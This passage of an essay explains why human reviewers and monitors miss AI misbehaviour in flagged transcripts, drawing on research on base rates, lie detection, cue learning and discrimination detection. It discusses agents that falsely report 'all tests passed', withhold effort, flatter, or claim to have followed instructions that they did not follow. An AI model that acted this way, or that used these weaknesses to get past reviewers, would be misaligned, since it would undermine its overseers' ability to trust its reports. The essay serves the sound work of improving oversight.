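Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct, or about one in 112. The monitor has made misbehaviour nearly 900 times as common in the reader's queue as in the full set, but its prevalence in the queue is still below 1%.

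Counts like these are called natural frequencies. They come from following one imagined group through each step, so the rarity of the behaviour is built into the numbers. The same result in probabilities requires Bayes' rule, where p is the base rate, h the share of bad transcripts that the monitor catches and f the share of clean ones that it flags:

share of flags that are real = ph / [ph + (1 − p)f]

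People reason better with counts than with probabilities. In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems with this structure. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of cases when the problems used probabilities and in 46% when they used counts, or "natural frequencies". A 2017 meta-analysis of 35 articles by McDowell and Jacobs found lower averages, about 4% and 24%. Most people get the answer wrong even with counts, so a company would do best to print the final figure as well as the counts behind it.

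Managers need that figure to judge the monitor, but showing it to reviewers might make them stricter about what they count as a real case. People become strict because they believe targets are rare, and an on-screen notice that only one flag in 112 is real would strengthen that belief. If reviewers see the figure, they should probably also see how much harm a miss would do.

A better monitor could help more than any change in the reader. If the monitor caught every bad transcript, the share of flags that are real would rise only from 0.9% to 1%, but cutting the false flags to a tenth would raise it to 8%. A filter that cut them by a factor of 185, as Anthropic's second stage did, would leave about 54 false flags and make 62% of the flags real. The reader would then no longer be searching for rare targets. But if the filter also threw out most of the real flags, as Anthropic's did in two cases,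 the reader would have no sign that anything was missing, because even with 72 of the 90 real flags gone, a quarter of the remaining flags would be real.

Now suppose a person reads 50 of the original, unfiltered flags a week, chosen at random. In about 64% of weeks, none of the 50 will be real. Over a year the person will read about 23 real ones and recognise 16 of them with a miss rate of 30%, or 21 with a miss rate of 7%. If the company has 50 million transcripts a week, the monitor will correctly flag more than 23,000 bad transcripts that year, and nearly all of them will go unread. The low-prevalence effect causes a much smaller loss, but it still matters because one confirmed case can start a search for others. With the higher miss rate, the first discovery takes about 3.2 weeks on average instead of 2.4.

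The shortage of reading time also affects which remedies are worthwhile. In Becker's eye-tracking experiment, a quarter of the displays in the probe condition were probes. At about the same rate, 12 of a reviewer's 50 weekly transcripts would be plants, leaving time for only 38 real flags. A reviewer who used to catch 68% of the misbehaviour in the transcripts they read would have to catch 89% to find as much as before, and Becker's students reached only 76%. Second readers also use up reading time. Two people who read the same 50 flags will find fewer bad transcripts than if each read a different 50, however independent their errors are. Both remedies make more sense when a good filter has already narrowed the flags to a small set.

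Planted transcripts are still useful for measuring how much reviewers miss, provided they are rare. A test in which half of the transcripts contain planted flaws would measure how reviewers perform when misbehaviour is common. A better model is the mammogram study by Evans and her colleagues, who added test cases slowly and suggest doing so as a routine quality check. But at one planted transcript a week, a company would need almost a year to collect 50 results, and a measured miss rate of 30% would still have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

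### From images to text

A reader can see a whole mammogram at once, but has to work through a long transcript piece by piece. The closest parallel in radiology is a CT scan, viewed as a stack of up to several hundred slices. According to Wolfe, radiologists seem to miss more targets by never looking at them when they search these stacks than when they search single images, possibly because they overestimate how much of the stack they have examined. People who skim a long agent log could easily make the same mistake. Early quitting may therefore be a bigger problem in transcripts than in most of the experiments above.

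A second difference is that misbehaviour in text often has no distinctive appearance. Becker's probes worked by drawing people's eyes to certain shapes, but the sentence "all tests passed" looks the same whether or not it is true. To check it, the reader has to compare it with a record of commands that may be hundreds of lines away, and practice at spotting the sentence won't help much with that. Software can find every such sentence and every command that ran a test, and put them side by side. The reviewer then checks a list of claims instead of searching for them, and quitting early leaves visible gaps in the list.

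Reviewers of flagged transcripts also know what they are looking for, which can make them miss other things. Wolfe and colleagues put a picture of a gorilla in a stack of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to look for signs of lung cancer, and only four reported the gorilla. Finding one target can also make people less likely to find a second in the same image. A reviewer who opens a transcript because a monitor suspects a false claim, and finds one, may well close it without noticing that the agent also copied a password.

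A biopsy can settle whether a mammogram showed cancer, but no such test exists for flattery or evasiveness. Of the tasks in this section, judging Levari's experiment proposals is the most like reviewing transcripts for these traits. People judged written descriptions against a vague standard, without being told whether they were right, and widened their definition as clear cases became rare. If a company halved the rate of flattery in its model, reviewers might start counting milder compliments and report that little had changed. The company could check for this by mixing in undated transcripts from before the change and seeing whether reviewers label them more harshly than they did the first time.

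## Detecting lies from many unreliable cues

An AI that flatters, evades or secretly withholds effort rarely leaves a conclusive sign in a transcript, so a reviewer has to combine many weak cues. Combining cues is harder than judging a single correlation, which people already do poorly when the correlation is weak. Psychologists have studied this problem most thoroughly in people trying to detect lies.

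People are poor at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of deception judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges. The judges classified 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths. People whose jobs involve judging honesty did no better than anyone else.

### The lens model

In 1952 the psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model to describe judgements based on imperfect cues. In this model, the cues form a lens between the truth and the judge's verdict. Each cue has a validity, which is its correlation with the truth, and a weight, which is its correlation with the verdict. For example, liars tend to give fewer details than honest speakers (a correlation of −0.20), and judges tend to disbelieve speakers who give few details (−0.37).

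When there are several cues, a researcher fits two formulas to them. One predicts whether the speaker lied, and the other predicts what the judge will say. This gives three correlations:

- predictability, between the first formula's predictions and the truth
- consistency, between the second formula's predictions and the judge's actual verdicts
- knowledge, between the predictions of the two formulas

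The judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between verdicts and truth, is their product:

accuracy = predictability × knowledge × consistency

Suppose an agent that holds back effort tends to run fewer tests and write vaguer notes. The two cues are uncorrelated, and each has a validity of 0.3. The best formula adds them, giving a predictability of √(0.3² + 0.3²), or 0.42. If a reviewer looks only at the tests, their knowledge is 0.71, the correlation between one cue and the sum of both. If the reviewer is also somewhat erratic, with a consistency of 0.8, accuracy falls to 0.42 × 0.71 × 0.8, or 0.24.

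The equation assumes that the formulas' errors in predicting the truth are unrelated to their errors in predicting the verdicts. If the reviewer also picks up on a real cue that nobody measured, the equation needs an extra term.

### Why people miss lies

Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, used the lens model to test two explanations for people's poor accuracy: people rely on the wrong cues, or the cues are too weak. They estimated predictability from 59 samples of speakers and consistency from 30, took a typical accuracy of 0.21 from earlier research, and solved the equation for knowledge:

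0.21 = 0.36 × 0.93 × 0.63

On these figures, people's use of the cues almost perfectly matches how well the cues indicate lying. The table shows how accuracy would change if one part of the equation changed and the rest stayed the same.

| Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.21 |
| Perfect knowledge | 0.23 |
| Perfect consistency | 0.33 |
| Perfect knowledge and consistency | 0.36 |
| Predictability of 0.80 | 0.47 |

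The 0.80 in the last row is the average predictability in 249 lens-model studies of other judgements, in which people's accuracy averaged 0.56. Hartwig and Bond conclude that people fail to detect lies mainly because the cues are weak. This would explain why training people to use better cues has hardly helped. In one experiment, training in cues unrelated to lying also helped slightly, perhaps because any training makes people try harder.

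Judges' verdicts about who was lying depended only weakly on eye contact (−0.15) and much more on whether the speaker seemed incompetent (0.59) or ambivalent (0.49). Surveys had suggested that people use the wrong cues, since the most common belief about liars in 51 of 58 countries was the false one that they avoid looking at people. A company that wants to know what its reviewers respond to should therefore ask them and also analyse their verdicts.

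Hartwig and Bond also found that cues correlated more strongly with verdicts than with actual lying, at 0.25 against 0.09 on average. This doesn't show that people overestimate how much the cues reveal, as Hartwig and Bond concluded, because even an ideal judge who used only these cues, with perfect weights, would show the same pattern. Since that judge's verdicts would depend on nothing else, each cue's correlation with them would be its correlation with lying divided by the predictability of lying from all the cues together, and 0.09 divided by 0.36 is 0.25.

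The 0.93 figure for knowledge is less certain than it looks. Hartwig and Bond inferred it from averages across different sets of studies, and calculate that it would fall to 0.73–0.86 if the unexplained parts were slightly correlated, as they are in other research. It also depends heavily on the 0.21 figure. A single judge who disbelieves 47% of lies and 39% of truths has a phi of only 0.08. Many of the studies averaged the verdicts of dozens of judges on each speaker, which cancels out some individual error, so 0.21 may be reasonable for a group. Individual reviewers are probably less consistent than a group average, and their knowledge of the cues may be below 0.93.

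### Is it blindness?

People may be poor at spotting lies because the cues contain little or no useful information. If lies and truths are equally common, a formula whose scores have a correlation of 0.36 with whether a statement is a lie would classify about 65% of statements correctly. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* puts the theoretical limit on accuracy from combined cues at 70%. It also describes a simulation in which a slight bias towards publishing positive results could have produced the existing evidence even if people could not use any of the cues to spot a lie.

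The average judge falls 46 percentage points short of perfect accuracy. By the 65% figure, 35 of those points would remain even if the judge made the best use of the cues that researchers have measured. Only the other 11 could be attributed to failing to notice cues, and part of that is inconsistency. A reviewer who fails to detect withheld effort in a transcript may likewise be using the available evidence almost as well as possible.

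People don't always use the available information well. Zheng, Rozenkrantz and Sharot (2024), in *Poor lie detection related to an under-reliance on statistical cues*, had people play a card game in which they could estimate the odds of a lie. Two players saw the same seven red and blue cards. A computer secretly picked one card for each player, and each player reported the colour of their card. A player who reported blue beat one who reported red, so players who drew red had a reason to lie. Participants then rated how honest the other player had been.

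The mix of cards is a strong cue to whether a player is lying. If players who draw red lie about it half the time, one in 13 reports of blue is a lie when six of the seven cards are blue, compared with three in four when only one card is blue. In the first experiment, 102 participants achieved a d-prime, a measure of how well they distinguished lies from truths, of 0.94, while a formula fitted to the true answers reached 1.44. Participants were also more suspicious in rounds where they had lied themselves, although their own lying was no evidence about the other player.

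Zheng and colleagues blame the gap on poor use of the cues, but participants' own lies had only a small effect on their suspicions, and they weighted the card odds much as the formula did. Inconsistency may therefore explain more of the gap. Either way, a tool that displayed the odds should help. Similarly, if an agent reports that a large program passed every test at the first attempt, a reviewer could use how often session logs show that happening.

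### Learning what the cues are worth

Reviewers might be able to learn from experience how to weigh cues. In a typical experiment on this kind of learning, a person sees several cues, predicts an outcome, learns the right answer, and repeats this a few hundred times. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) lists 315 references on the subject. Smedslund published the first experiment with multiple cues in 1955, and found that people learned slowly and inefficiently, and that some learned much more than others.

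People do better when the cues are strong. In a 1965 experiment, Peterson, Hammond and Summers gave 57 people 200 trials with three cues. The best possible predictions would have correlated 0.83 with the outcome, and people's predictions reached about 0.73. People ranked the cues correctly and gave them close to the ideal weights. Their consistency was about 0.90, so even here they lost some accuracy by applying their own rule unevenly. Uhl found in 1963 that people did worst when the cues differed slightly in importance, and much better when one cue clearly mattered more than the rest.

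Weak cues are hard to learn because each known answer provides little evidence about them. A learner with perfect memory would need about 20 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting a cue with a validity of 0.6, but about 780 for a validity of 0.1. Transcript reviewers often don't find out whether they were right, and what they have learned can become outdated when a new model replaces the old one. In another experiment by Peterson and colleagues, 29 nurses ranked three cues correctly within 20 trials, but when the most and least useful cues were swapped halfway through, they needed about 60 trials to rank them correctly again.

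People can learn faster when they are told how the cues relate to the outcome than when they see only the right answers. In 1965, Newton asked people to predict students' grades from four cues and never showed them the actual grades. Those who were told each cue's validity, or how well it predicted grades, became more accurate. In the same year, Todd and Hammond gave 72 students a task with three visual cues. Students who could compare the cues' validities with the weights they had given them did better than those who saw only the right answer after each trial. Seeing the right answers as well did not improve their performance further.

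Castellan (1972), in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, found that giving students more feedback than the right answer did not make their predictions more accurate. The 972 students used a figure's shape and the direction of its stripes to predict which of two arrows would appear. All of them saw the right answer after each of 300 trials. Every 10 or 20 trials, some also saw how well each cue predicted the arrow, how much weight they had given each cue, both of these, or their percentage of correct predictions.

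Students may have had little need for the messages, because they could learn the best strategy from the right answers alone. That strategy was always to follow one cue, which had a validity of about 0.6. Students also had only five seconds to read each message. Castellan mentions an earlier study in which correlations did not help people with a curved relationship, but graphs or verbal descriptions of it did. A company that has calculated the validity of its cues might therefore help reviewers more by telling them that "agents that withheld effort ran no tests in 30% of sessions, against 20% for other agents" than by giving them a correlation of 0.1.

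### Adding up the cues or relying on one

A company could let a formula combine the cues instead of teaching people to do it. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that people are good at choosing cues and knowing what each one indicates, but bad at combining them. A sum that gives every cue equal weight often predicts better than expert judgement. In one of Dawes's examples, people's predictions of graduate students' grades correlated at 0.33 with the actual grades, while an equally weighted sum of the same cues correlated at 0.60.

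The cues can be human judgements. In a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, rated several features of each, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients lived, but a formula that combined the feature ratings did. The pathologists had picked up relevant information but lost it when they combined the features into one overall rating.

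Another approach is to ignore all but the best cue. Which method works best depends on how evenly the validity is spread. The table gives the accuracy of three methods for invented sets of ten cues that are unrelated to one another:

| Validities of the ten cues | Ideal weights | Equal weights | Best cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| One 0.30, nine 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
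| One 0.40, nine 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.40 |

Nobody knows the ideal weights in advance, and weights estimated from a small sample partly fit its noise. With the cues in the middle row, weights estimated from 100 labelled transcripts would reach an accuracy of about 0.35 on new ones, which is worse than equal weights, and it would take about 200 transcripts to match them. But equal weights require someone to know whether each cue suggests lying or honesty. If three of the nine weaker cues were counted in the wrong direction, accuracy would fall from 0.38 to 0.19.

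Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, tested the single-cue approach in nine studies. Participants read or watched true and false accounts of recent activities, such as walking around a campus, and rated only how detailed each account was. In two of the studies, with 338 people in all, classifying statements by their average detail rating was right 65% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% to 52% for the average verdict of people who could use any cue. In another study, four interviewers rated detail on a scale from 0 to 10 and accepted as true any account that scored six or more. They judged 35 of the 44 people correctly. The choice of cue mattered, because people who rated how often speakers looked away could barely separate lies from truths.

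These comparisons were mostly with unguided judgement. In the last two studies, Verschuere and colleagues compared rating detail alone with rating four cues, including detail, before giving a verdict. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated both with 549 new participants:

| | Original: one cue | Original: four cues | Replication: one cue | Replication: four cues |
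|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explicit rule for the verdict (Study 8) | 58.9% | 54.3% | 62.4% | 64.2% |
| Explicit rule for the single cue (Study 9) | 66.4% | 59.1% | 67.0% | 64.2% |

The advantage of a single cue disappeared without an explicit rule, and shrank from about seven percentage points to three with one. Zickfeld and Elbæk count the smaller advantage as a successful replication, but in their Bayesian analysis the new data were only 1.23 times as likely if the advantage was real as if there was none.

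The rule may therefore have helped more than ignoring the other cues did. A fairer test would also give the four-cue group a rule, such as adding up the four ratings and accepting any account above a certain total. Verschuere and colleagues mention a study that supports this idea, in which participants rated accounts on 11 cues and correctly gave true ones higher scores for detail, but their final verdicts were no better than chance. Like Einhorn's pathologists, they recorded useful information but failed to use it.

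A single cue is also easy to fake. Verschuere and colleagues acknowledge that liars with more at stake might add details to seem credible. *Does (Biasing) Nonverbal Information Deteriorate the Accuracy of the Take-the-Best Heuristic* (Lob, Chakir and colleagues, 2024) found that relying on one cue beat unguided judgement in three more studies, but misleading body language still partly swayed people who used the method. Detail is a particularly doubtful cue for AI transcripts, because people find it hard to invent a convincing account on the spot, whereas a language model can add file names, times and error messages to a false report with no apparent effort.

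### Labelling AI conversations in two steps

In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used a procedure much like Einhorn's to find failures in conversations between people and ChatGPT. AI judges disagreed too much when asked directly whether a conversation had failed, so Potts and Sudhof first had models tag each turn for 63 signals, such as the user expressing frustration or the AI acknowledging a correction. An AI judge then read only a summary of the tags and decided whether the conversation had failed.

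Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each judged the same 10,000 conversations. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. The two models' kappa was 0.62 when they read only the conversations, 0.77 when they read both the conversations and the tags, and 0.84 when they read only the tags.

Higher agreement doesn't prove higher accuracy, and the method's design partly explains the higher agreement here. Both judges read the same summary, which pooled tags from three models and so hid most disagreements about individual signals. If all three models overlooked a false statement, both judges would probably agree that nothing had gone wrong. The second step also relied on a model's judgement instead of a fixed formula. Testing whether the method is more accurate would require checking both kinds of verdict against conversations where the right answer is known.

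If Opus's labels are roughly right, user complaints are a poor cue for failures. Opus labelled 63% of 100,000 conversations as failures, and in 79% of those the user gave no open sign of a problem. Many users had sent only one message and so had little chance to complain. In longer conversations, that share fell to 50%. The original answers came from models released in 2023 and 2024. When newer models answered a sample of the same prompts, fewer than 10% of their answers failed, but most of those failures still drew no open sign of a problem from the user.

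### Reports of work and the work itself

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether people could tell from an AI agent's written answers whether it had followed instructions. For example, an agent might agree to open 50 files one at a time, then process them all with one command. Ten raters without special expertise judged 29 items from the text alone, and Shin excluded one rater who had seen information about the agents' tool use. The agent had complied in 15 of the items, and the majority of the remaining nine raters did not identify any of those correctly.

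The group's score of zero on the 15 compliant sessions could come from guessing, because majority votes can exaggerate poor performance. If each rater guessed among three categories and a verdict needed five of the nine votes, the group would be right about only 14% of the compliant sessions and would miss all 15 about one time in ten. A strict criterion for compliance could also explain the score, and ruling that out would require the results for the other sessions. However, the raters' low agreement, a kappa of 0.13, fits guesswork better than a shared strict criterion.

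Shin argues that no reader, human or AI, could reliably detect the difference from text alone. The argument rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem which implies that no analysis of a text can extract more information about the agent's actions than the text contains. The theorem does not rule out weak cues in the text, and the results from AI judges suggest there may have been some. Judges that read the same items averaged 40% to 53% accuracy, and the best reached 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Checking the log of the agent's tool use was at least 95% accurate.

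People can do far better with other questions about AI text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked five such people whether a person or an AI had written each of 300 articles. The majority vote was wrong about only one article. Voting helps here because the individuals are already accurate. If five people are each right 90% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right 99% of the time.

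Detecting AI-written text differs from detecting an AI's lies mainly in how predictable the cues are. An AI's habits of vocabulary and structure recur throughout an article, so a reader sees many cues that an AI wrote it, and people who use AI often have had plenty of practice recognising them. That practice doesn't help them judge a claim such as "I read each file individually" or "all tests passed", which looks the same whether or not it is true.

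A better approach is to create a stronger cue. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, all participants had touched a briefcase, but only some had stolen a wallet from it. When interviewers first revealed that they had found fingerprints on the briefcase, liars gave plausible explanations and observers could not tell true denials from false ones. When interviewers asked about the briefcase before mentioning the fingerprints, many liars denied having been near it. Shin uses a similar method on AI agents, planting errors in the files and checking whether the agent reports them. An agent that never opened a file is unlikely to mention an error in it, even if the rest of its report is convincing.

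## Salary discrimination shown case by case and in one table

A company can underpay women without any single salary looking wrong, because most salaries could have an innocent explanation, such as less experience or a weaker year. Someone has to compare many employees to see the pattern. Psychologists have used this problem to test whether people notice more when the same facts are laid out differently. None of the experiments involved AI transcripts, but a company with a set of labelled transcripts faces the same choice between showing reviewers one case at a time and showing them a table.

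### Ten departments

In the 1980s the psychologist Faye Crosby led research on 182 men and 163 women with comparable ages, training and jobs. The women earned significantly less on average, and most of them considered sex discrimination a serious social problem, but only 13 thought that they and women in general were being shortchanged. Gilbert's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* lists several possible motives for this, including a wish to believe that the world is just. But a woman who knows only her own salary and a few of her colleagues' has very little evidence to judge by.

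In 1986 Crosby and her colleagues published an experiment on people with no such personal stake. They gave students the sex, performance and pay data of an imaginary company that discriminated in all ten of its departments. Half of the students saw all the data in one large table, and the other half saw one department at a time. According to Gilbert, the students who saw the large table were much more likely to spot the discrimination.

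Without a fair company for comparison, this result can't show whether the table improved the students' sensitivity or only loosened their criterion.

Rutte and colleagues (1994), in *Organization of Information and the Detection of Gender Discrimination*, also used an imaginary company with ten departments, in which either the women or the men were underpaid for their qualifications. People easily detected the discrimination when the better-qualified sex in a department earned less ("ordinal inequity"). They had more trouble detecting it when that sex earned more, but not by enough to reflect its better qualifications.

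### One visible error among six

A smaller invented company shows both effects. It has six departments of equal size, each with as many women as men. A fair salary is $1,000 for each point of an employee's qualification score. The company pays men fairly and underpays every woman by $4,000.

| Department | Women's average score | Women's average salary | Men's average score | Men's average salary |
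|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $56,000 | 66 | $66,000 |
| B | 70 | $66,000 | 64 | $64,000 |
| C | 58 | $54,000 | 65 | $65,000 |
| D | 68 | $64,000 | 66 | $66,000 |
| E | 72 | $68,000 | 65 | $65,000 |
| F | 62 | $58,000 | 64 | $64,000 |
| Whole company | 65 | $61,000 | 65 | $65,000 |

Someone who reads one department at a time, without knowing the pay rule, will probably object only to department D, where the women are better qualified and earn less. In the other five, the better-qualified sex earns more, which looks fair. The reader may well conclude that one department made a mistake.

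The full table lets readers compare across departments. For example, women in department B score 70 and earn the same as men in department A who score 66. The bottom row shows the pattern more plainly, because women and men have equal qualifications on average but the women earn $4,000 less. Much of a table's benefit may come from a row like that, since without it the reader has to compare 24 numbers.

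The company underpays women by $4,000 in every department, and Department D stands out only because of its employees' scores. Women who score higher than men end up with lower salaries only where their lead is less than four points. If the women in D scored 74, they would earn $70,000, more than the men, and the discrimination there would be much harder to see.

Something similar could happen when a reviewer compares an agent's answers in pairs. The reviewer would probably notice if one customer made an easier request than another and still got code with more flaws. But if that customer's request had been harder, the reviewer would attribute the flaws to its difficulty, even if difficulty explained only half of them.

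People in the 1994 experiment also judged the discrimination more unfair when it hurt women than when it hurt men. *Detecting Salary Discrimination Against Male and Female Managers* (Rutte and Messick, 1996) reports two further experiments with ten departments. Judgements of fairness depended on the amount of information and its format, and men and women judged differently. A better layout may therefore help people see a salary gap without making them agree on how unfair it is.

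### Successive cases, summary tables and time lines

Misbehaviour, unlike a salary, is usually a yes/no matter. In 1965 the psychologists William Ward and Herbert Jenkins compared ways of presenting data on yes/no events. Shaklee and Tucker report that people judged more accurately from a table than from a series of individual cases.

Ward and Jenkins also had a group who read the cases before seeing the table. This group did worse than the people who saw only the table, so reading the cases seems to have interfered with using the summary. One possible reason is that people form an impression early and adjust it too little. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* reports that the first evidence people see about a cause lastingly affects how strong they think it is. A reviewer who read three bad transcripts that involved deadlines on the first morning might let that first impression influence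 how they interpret a later table.

People who see cases one by one may also rely partly on something other than the difference between the two rates. Jenkins and Ward (1965), in *Judgment of Contingency Between Responses and Outcomes*, had people complete 60 trials and then judge how much their responses controlled an outcome. Some people judged by their number of successes, which can be high even if their responses make no difference. Showing them the correct answers to two practice problems reduced this error but did not lead more of them to compare the rates.

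A table saves people from counting, but they still have to know how to use the counts. Shaklee and Tucker gave 80 tenth-grade students packs of cards about plants, cakes and patients, and told half of the students to sort each pack into a labelled two-by-two grid. Both groups solved about 1.75 of every three problems, but half of the students who weren't told to sort their cards did so anyway, which would have hidden some of the benefit of sorting. A five-minute talk about what it means for two things to vary together raised the score slightly, from 1.6 to 1.9. Only 14 of the 80 students answered as if they were comparing rates, so a company that gives its reviewers a contingency table should include the two rates as well as the counts.

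An agent's log is closer to a time line than to a pack of cards. In *Judging response-outcome relations*, Wasserman and Shaklee (1984) asked college students whether tapping a wire made a radio buzz or stopped it from buzzing. Some students saw the taps and buzzes along a time line, and others saw a table of counts. Students who saw an unbroken time line rated the effect as weaker when tapping prevented the buzz than when it caused the buzz, even though the effects were equally strong. They were also more easily misled by how often the radio buzzed overall. Students who saw tables judged causing and preventing about equally.

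Dividing the time line into separate units reduced the first problem. On an unbroken line, it isn't obvious what counts as an occasion when nobody tapped and nothing buzzed, so people may fail to count those occasions. A reviewer reading a long log has the same difficulty. To find out whether a warning in the system prompt stops an agent from skipping its tests, they need to count the times the agent could have skipped them and didn't. Software could mark those times in the log before anyone reads it.

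### Flagging unfair pay decisions

The experiments above mostly measured whether people saw a relationship. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues instead asked people to flag individual decisions, a task closer to transcript review than the others. Many of the decisions were fair, so the researchers could separate sensitivity from criterion.

Participants first learned a company's rule that employees deserved a raise if their three scores averaged above 3.5. Once participants had predicted 18 out of 20 decisions correctly, the researchers told them about complaints of bias. Participants then looked through 256 fairly close decisions, each shown with the employee's scores, name and portrait, and flagged those that might be biased. In the first study, a quarter of the decisions broke the rule, always by denying a raise to a woman who deserved it or giving one to a man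 who didn't.

The 247 participants in that study had a d-prime of 1.66 and were slightly reluctant to flag overall, but they flagged denied raises much more readily than granted ones. The model's estimates imply that they flagged about 83% of unjust denials and 24% of just denials, compared with 66% of unjust raises and 11% of just raises. They caught a larger share of unjust denials than of unjust raises mainly because they were more willing to flag any denial.

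The table shows what moved each measure across the three studies of pay raises, in standard deviations on the scale of evidence.

| Factor | Effect on criterion | Effect on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| The decision denied a raise | Looser by 0.24 to 0.52 | Higher by 0.07 in the largest balanced study, not significant in the first |
| The decision fitted the stereotype (woman denied or man granted) | Looser by 0.10 when the errors also fitted it, and by 0.04 when they had no link with gender | None found |
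| The participant was a man | Stricter by about 0.05 | Higher by 0.14 to 0.32 |

Jakob and colleagues suspect that the last difference in sensitivity reflects which men and women signed up. It was just as large when the task had nothing to do with discrimination.

The effect of harm can be explained by participants' own preference for granting raises. In another version, participants saw no company decisions and decided for themselves who should get a raise. When in doubt, they tended to grant one. A denial would therefore clash with their own view more often than a raise would, even if they had no special suspicion of harmful decisions. Similarly, transcript reviewers may flag refusals because they would have answered the question themselves. If so, the company should clarify its rule on refusals, since training reviewers to look harder for misbehaviour wouldn't help.

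### A strong pattern that people hardly used

Sensitivity in these studies means recognising a decision that breaks the rule for raises. A participant could do that perfectly without noticing that gender mattered. To see whether people noticed the pattern, Jakob and colleagues varied which employees the errors harmed.

In the first study, equal numbers of women and men deserved a raise, but the company denied one to 75% of the women and 25% of the men. This association (phi = 0.5) is much stronger than the one between deadlines and false claims in the invented transcripts (phi = 0.11). Every raise for a woman and every denial for a man was correct, so someone who had fully learned the pattern would never have flagged one. Participants shifted their criterion by only about 0.1, which changes the share of decisions they flag by a few percentage points.

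When the errors favoured women instead, the shift disappeared but did not reverse. Afterwards, participants rated the direction of the company's bias from 0 (strongly against men) to 4 (strongly against women). The average was 3.01 when the company disfavoured women and 1.62 when it disfavoured men. Participants had therefore noticed the direction in both cases, but measured from the midpoint of 2, they rated the bias against men less than half as strong as the bias against women. With no gender link, the average was 2.24, slightly on the side of the stereotype.

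In a fourth study, the company assigned trainees to one of two equally respected departments. Gender had the same strong link with the assignments, but there was no stereotype about which sex belonged in which department. Participants were good at spotting wrong assignments, with a d-prime of 2.18, yet the gender pattern had no significant effect on which ones they flagged. When asked how common each kind of error had been, they gave estimates that differed by only 0.16 standard deviations between the kinds that had happened and the kinds that hadn't, compared with 1.21 in the version with raises.

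That study changed two things at once, because wrong assignments also did less harm than a lost raise, and participants may have cared less about who received them. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments on expectation. Participants read 256 short, uniform records, each showing gender, and made almost no use of a correlation (phi = 0.5) that they had no reason to look for.

### The hired and the rejected

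Even a correct summary can mislead if it covers only one outcome. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, told 448 Americans about a school principal who hired half of the applicants for teaching jobs. Women made up 20% of the applicants and were as well qualified as the men. Some people learned that 20% of those hired were women, and the others learned that 20% of those rejected were women. Each fact implies the other, but on average the first group thought the principal discriminated against women and the second thought the principal discriminated against men.

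According to Hsee and Li, the effect occurs because people consider only the list in front of them and expect it to be split evenly. When they asked other people for the ideal share of women on each list, the average answer was just under 50%, although only a fifth of the applicants were women. The effect disappeared when the two groups were equally common among the candidates.

People still respond to real discrimination, but whether they see the list of employees kept or the list of those dismissed can outweigh it. In one condition of an experiment, a company favoured southerners. For every 100 employees, it kept 25 of the 30 southerners and 25 of the 70 northerners, so southerners made up half of the employees kept and a tenth of those dismissed. People who saw only the list of employees kept nevertheless gave an average rating of 5.51 on a nine-point scale, slightly on the side of discrimination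 against southerners. Those who saw the list of dismissed employees gave 4.36, correctly on the side of discrimination in favour of southerners.

Carelessness doesn't explain the effect. In one experiment, about 96% of participants answered every comprehension question correctly and could work out the missing list, and the effect remained among them. In another, people read about a college that admitted half of its applicants. A prompt to think about the information did not help, but a prompt to calculate the missing numbers did:

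| | Saw those admitted | Saw those rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Told to think about the case | 5.55 | 4.72 |
| Asked to work out the other list | 4.97 | 4.95 |

The second prompt contained no new information. Hsee and Li note that it cancelled the effect without reversing it, probably because people had already formed an impression from the first list. This result is milder than Ward and Jenkins's, because a later calculation did correct an earlier impression. But the participants had read only a short description, and a reviewer who has spent a week on transcripts may find it harder to revise an opinion.

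The same thing can happen to an investigator who sees only the 20 false claims in the invented set, which are split evenly between prompts with and without a deadline. To correct this, a company could ask the investigator to record how many clean transcripts mention a deadline, and only then to give an opinion.

### How much correlation a graph can show

Graphs can make patterns visible that are hard to find in columns of numbers, but weak correlations remain difficult to see. In 2010 the vision researchers Ronald Rensink and Gideon Baldridge studied scatterplots, which show each case as a dot whose position gives its values on two variables. They put two plots of 100 dots side by side and asked people which had the stronger correlation. The just-noticeable difference is the gap in correlation at which people answer correctly 75% of the time. It follows a simple law, where r is the correlation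 and k and b are constants fitted to people's answers:

just-noticeable difference = k(1/b − r)

With k at 0.2 and b at 0.9, which are roughly typical values, the just-noticeable difference is 0.04 when r is 0.9 and 0.20 when r is 0.1. People can easily tell 0.9 from 0.8, but they have trouble telling 0.1 from zero because that gap is only about half the just-noticeable difference. If accuracy follows the usual bell-curve model, they would pick the right plot about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

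A statistical test does much better with the same data if there are enough dots. With 100 dots, a correlation of 0.1 could easily be chance, because unrelated variables produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a third of the time. With 1,000 dots, that happens less than once in 500 tries.

The same law implies how strong a correlation looks. Adding up just-noticeable steps from zero gives

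perceived correlation = ln(1 − br) / ln(1 − b)

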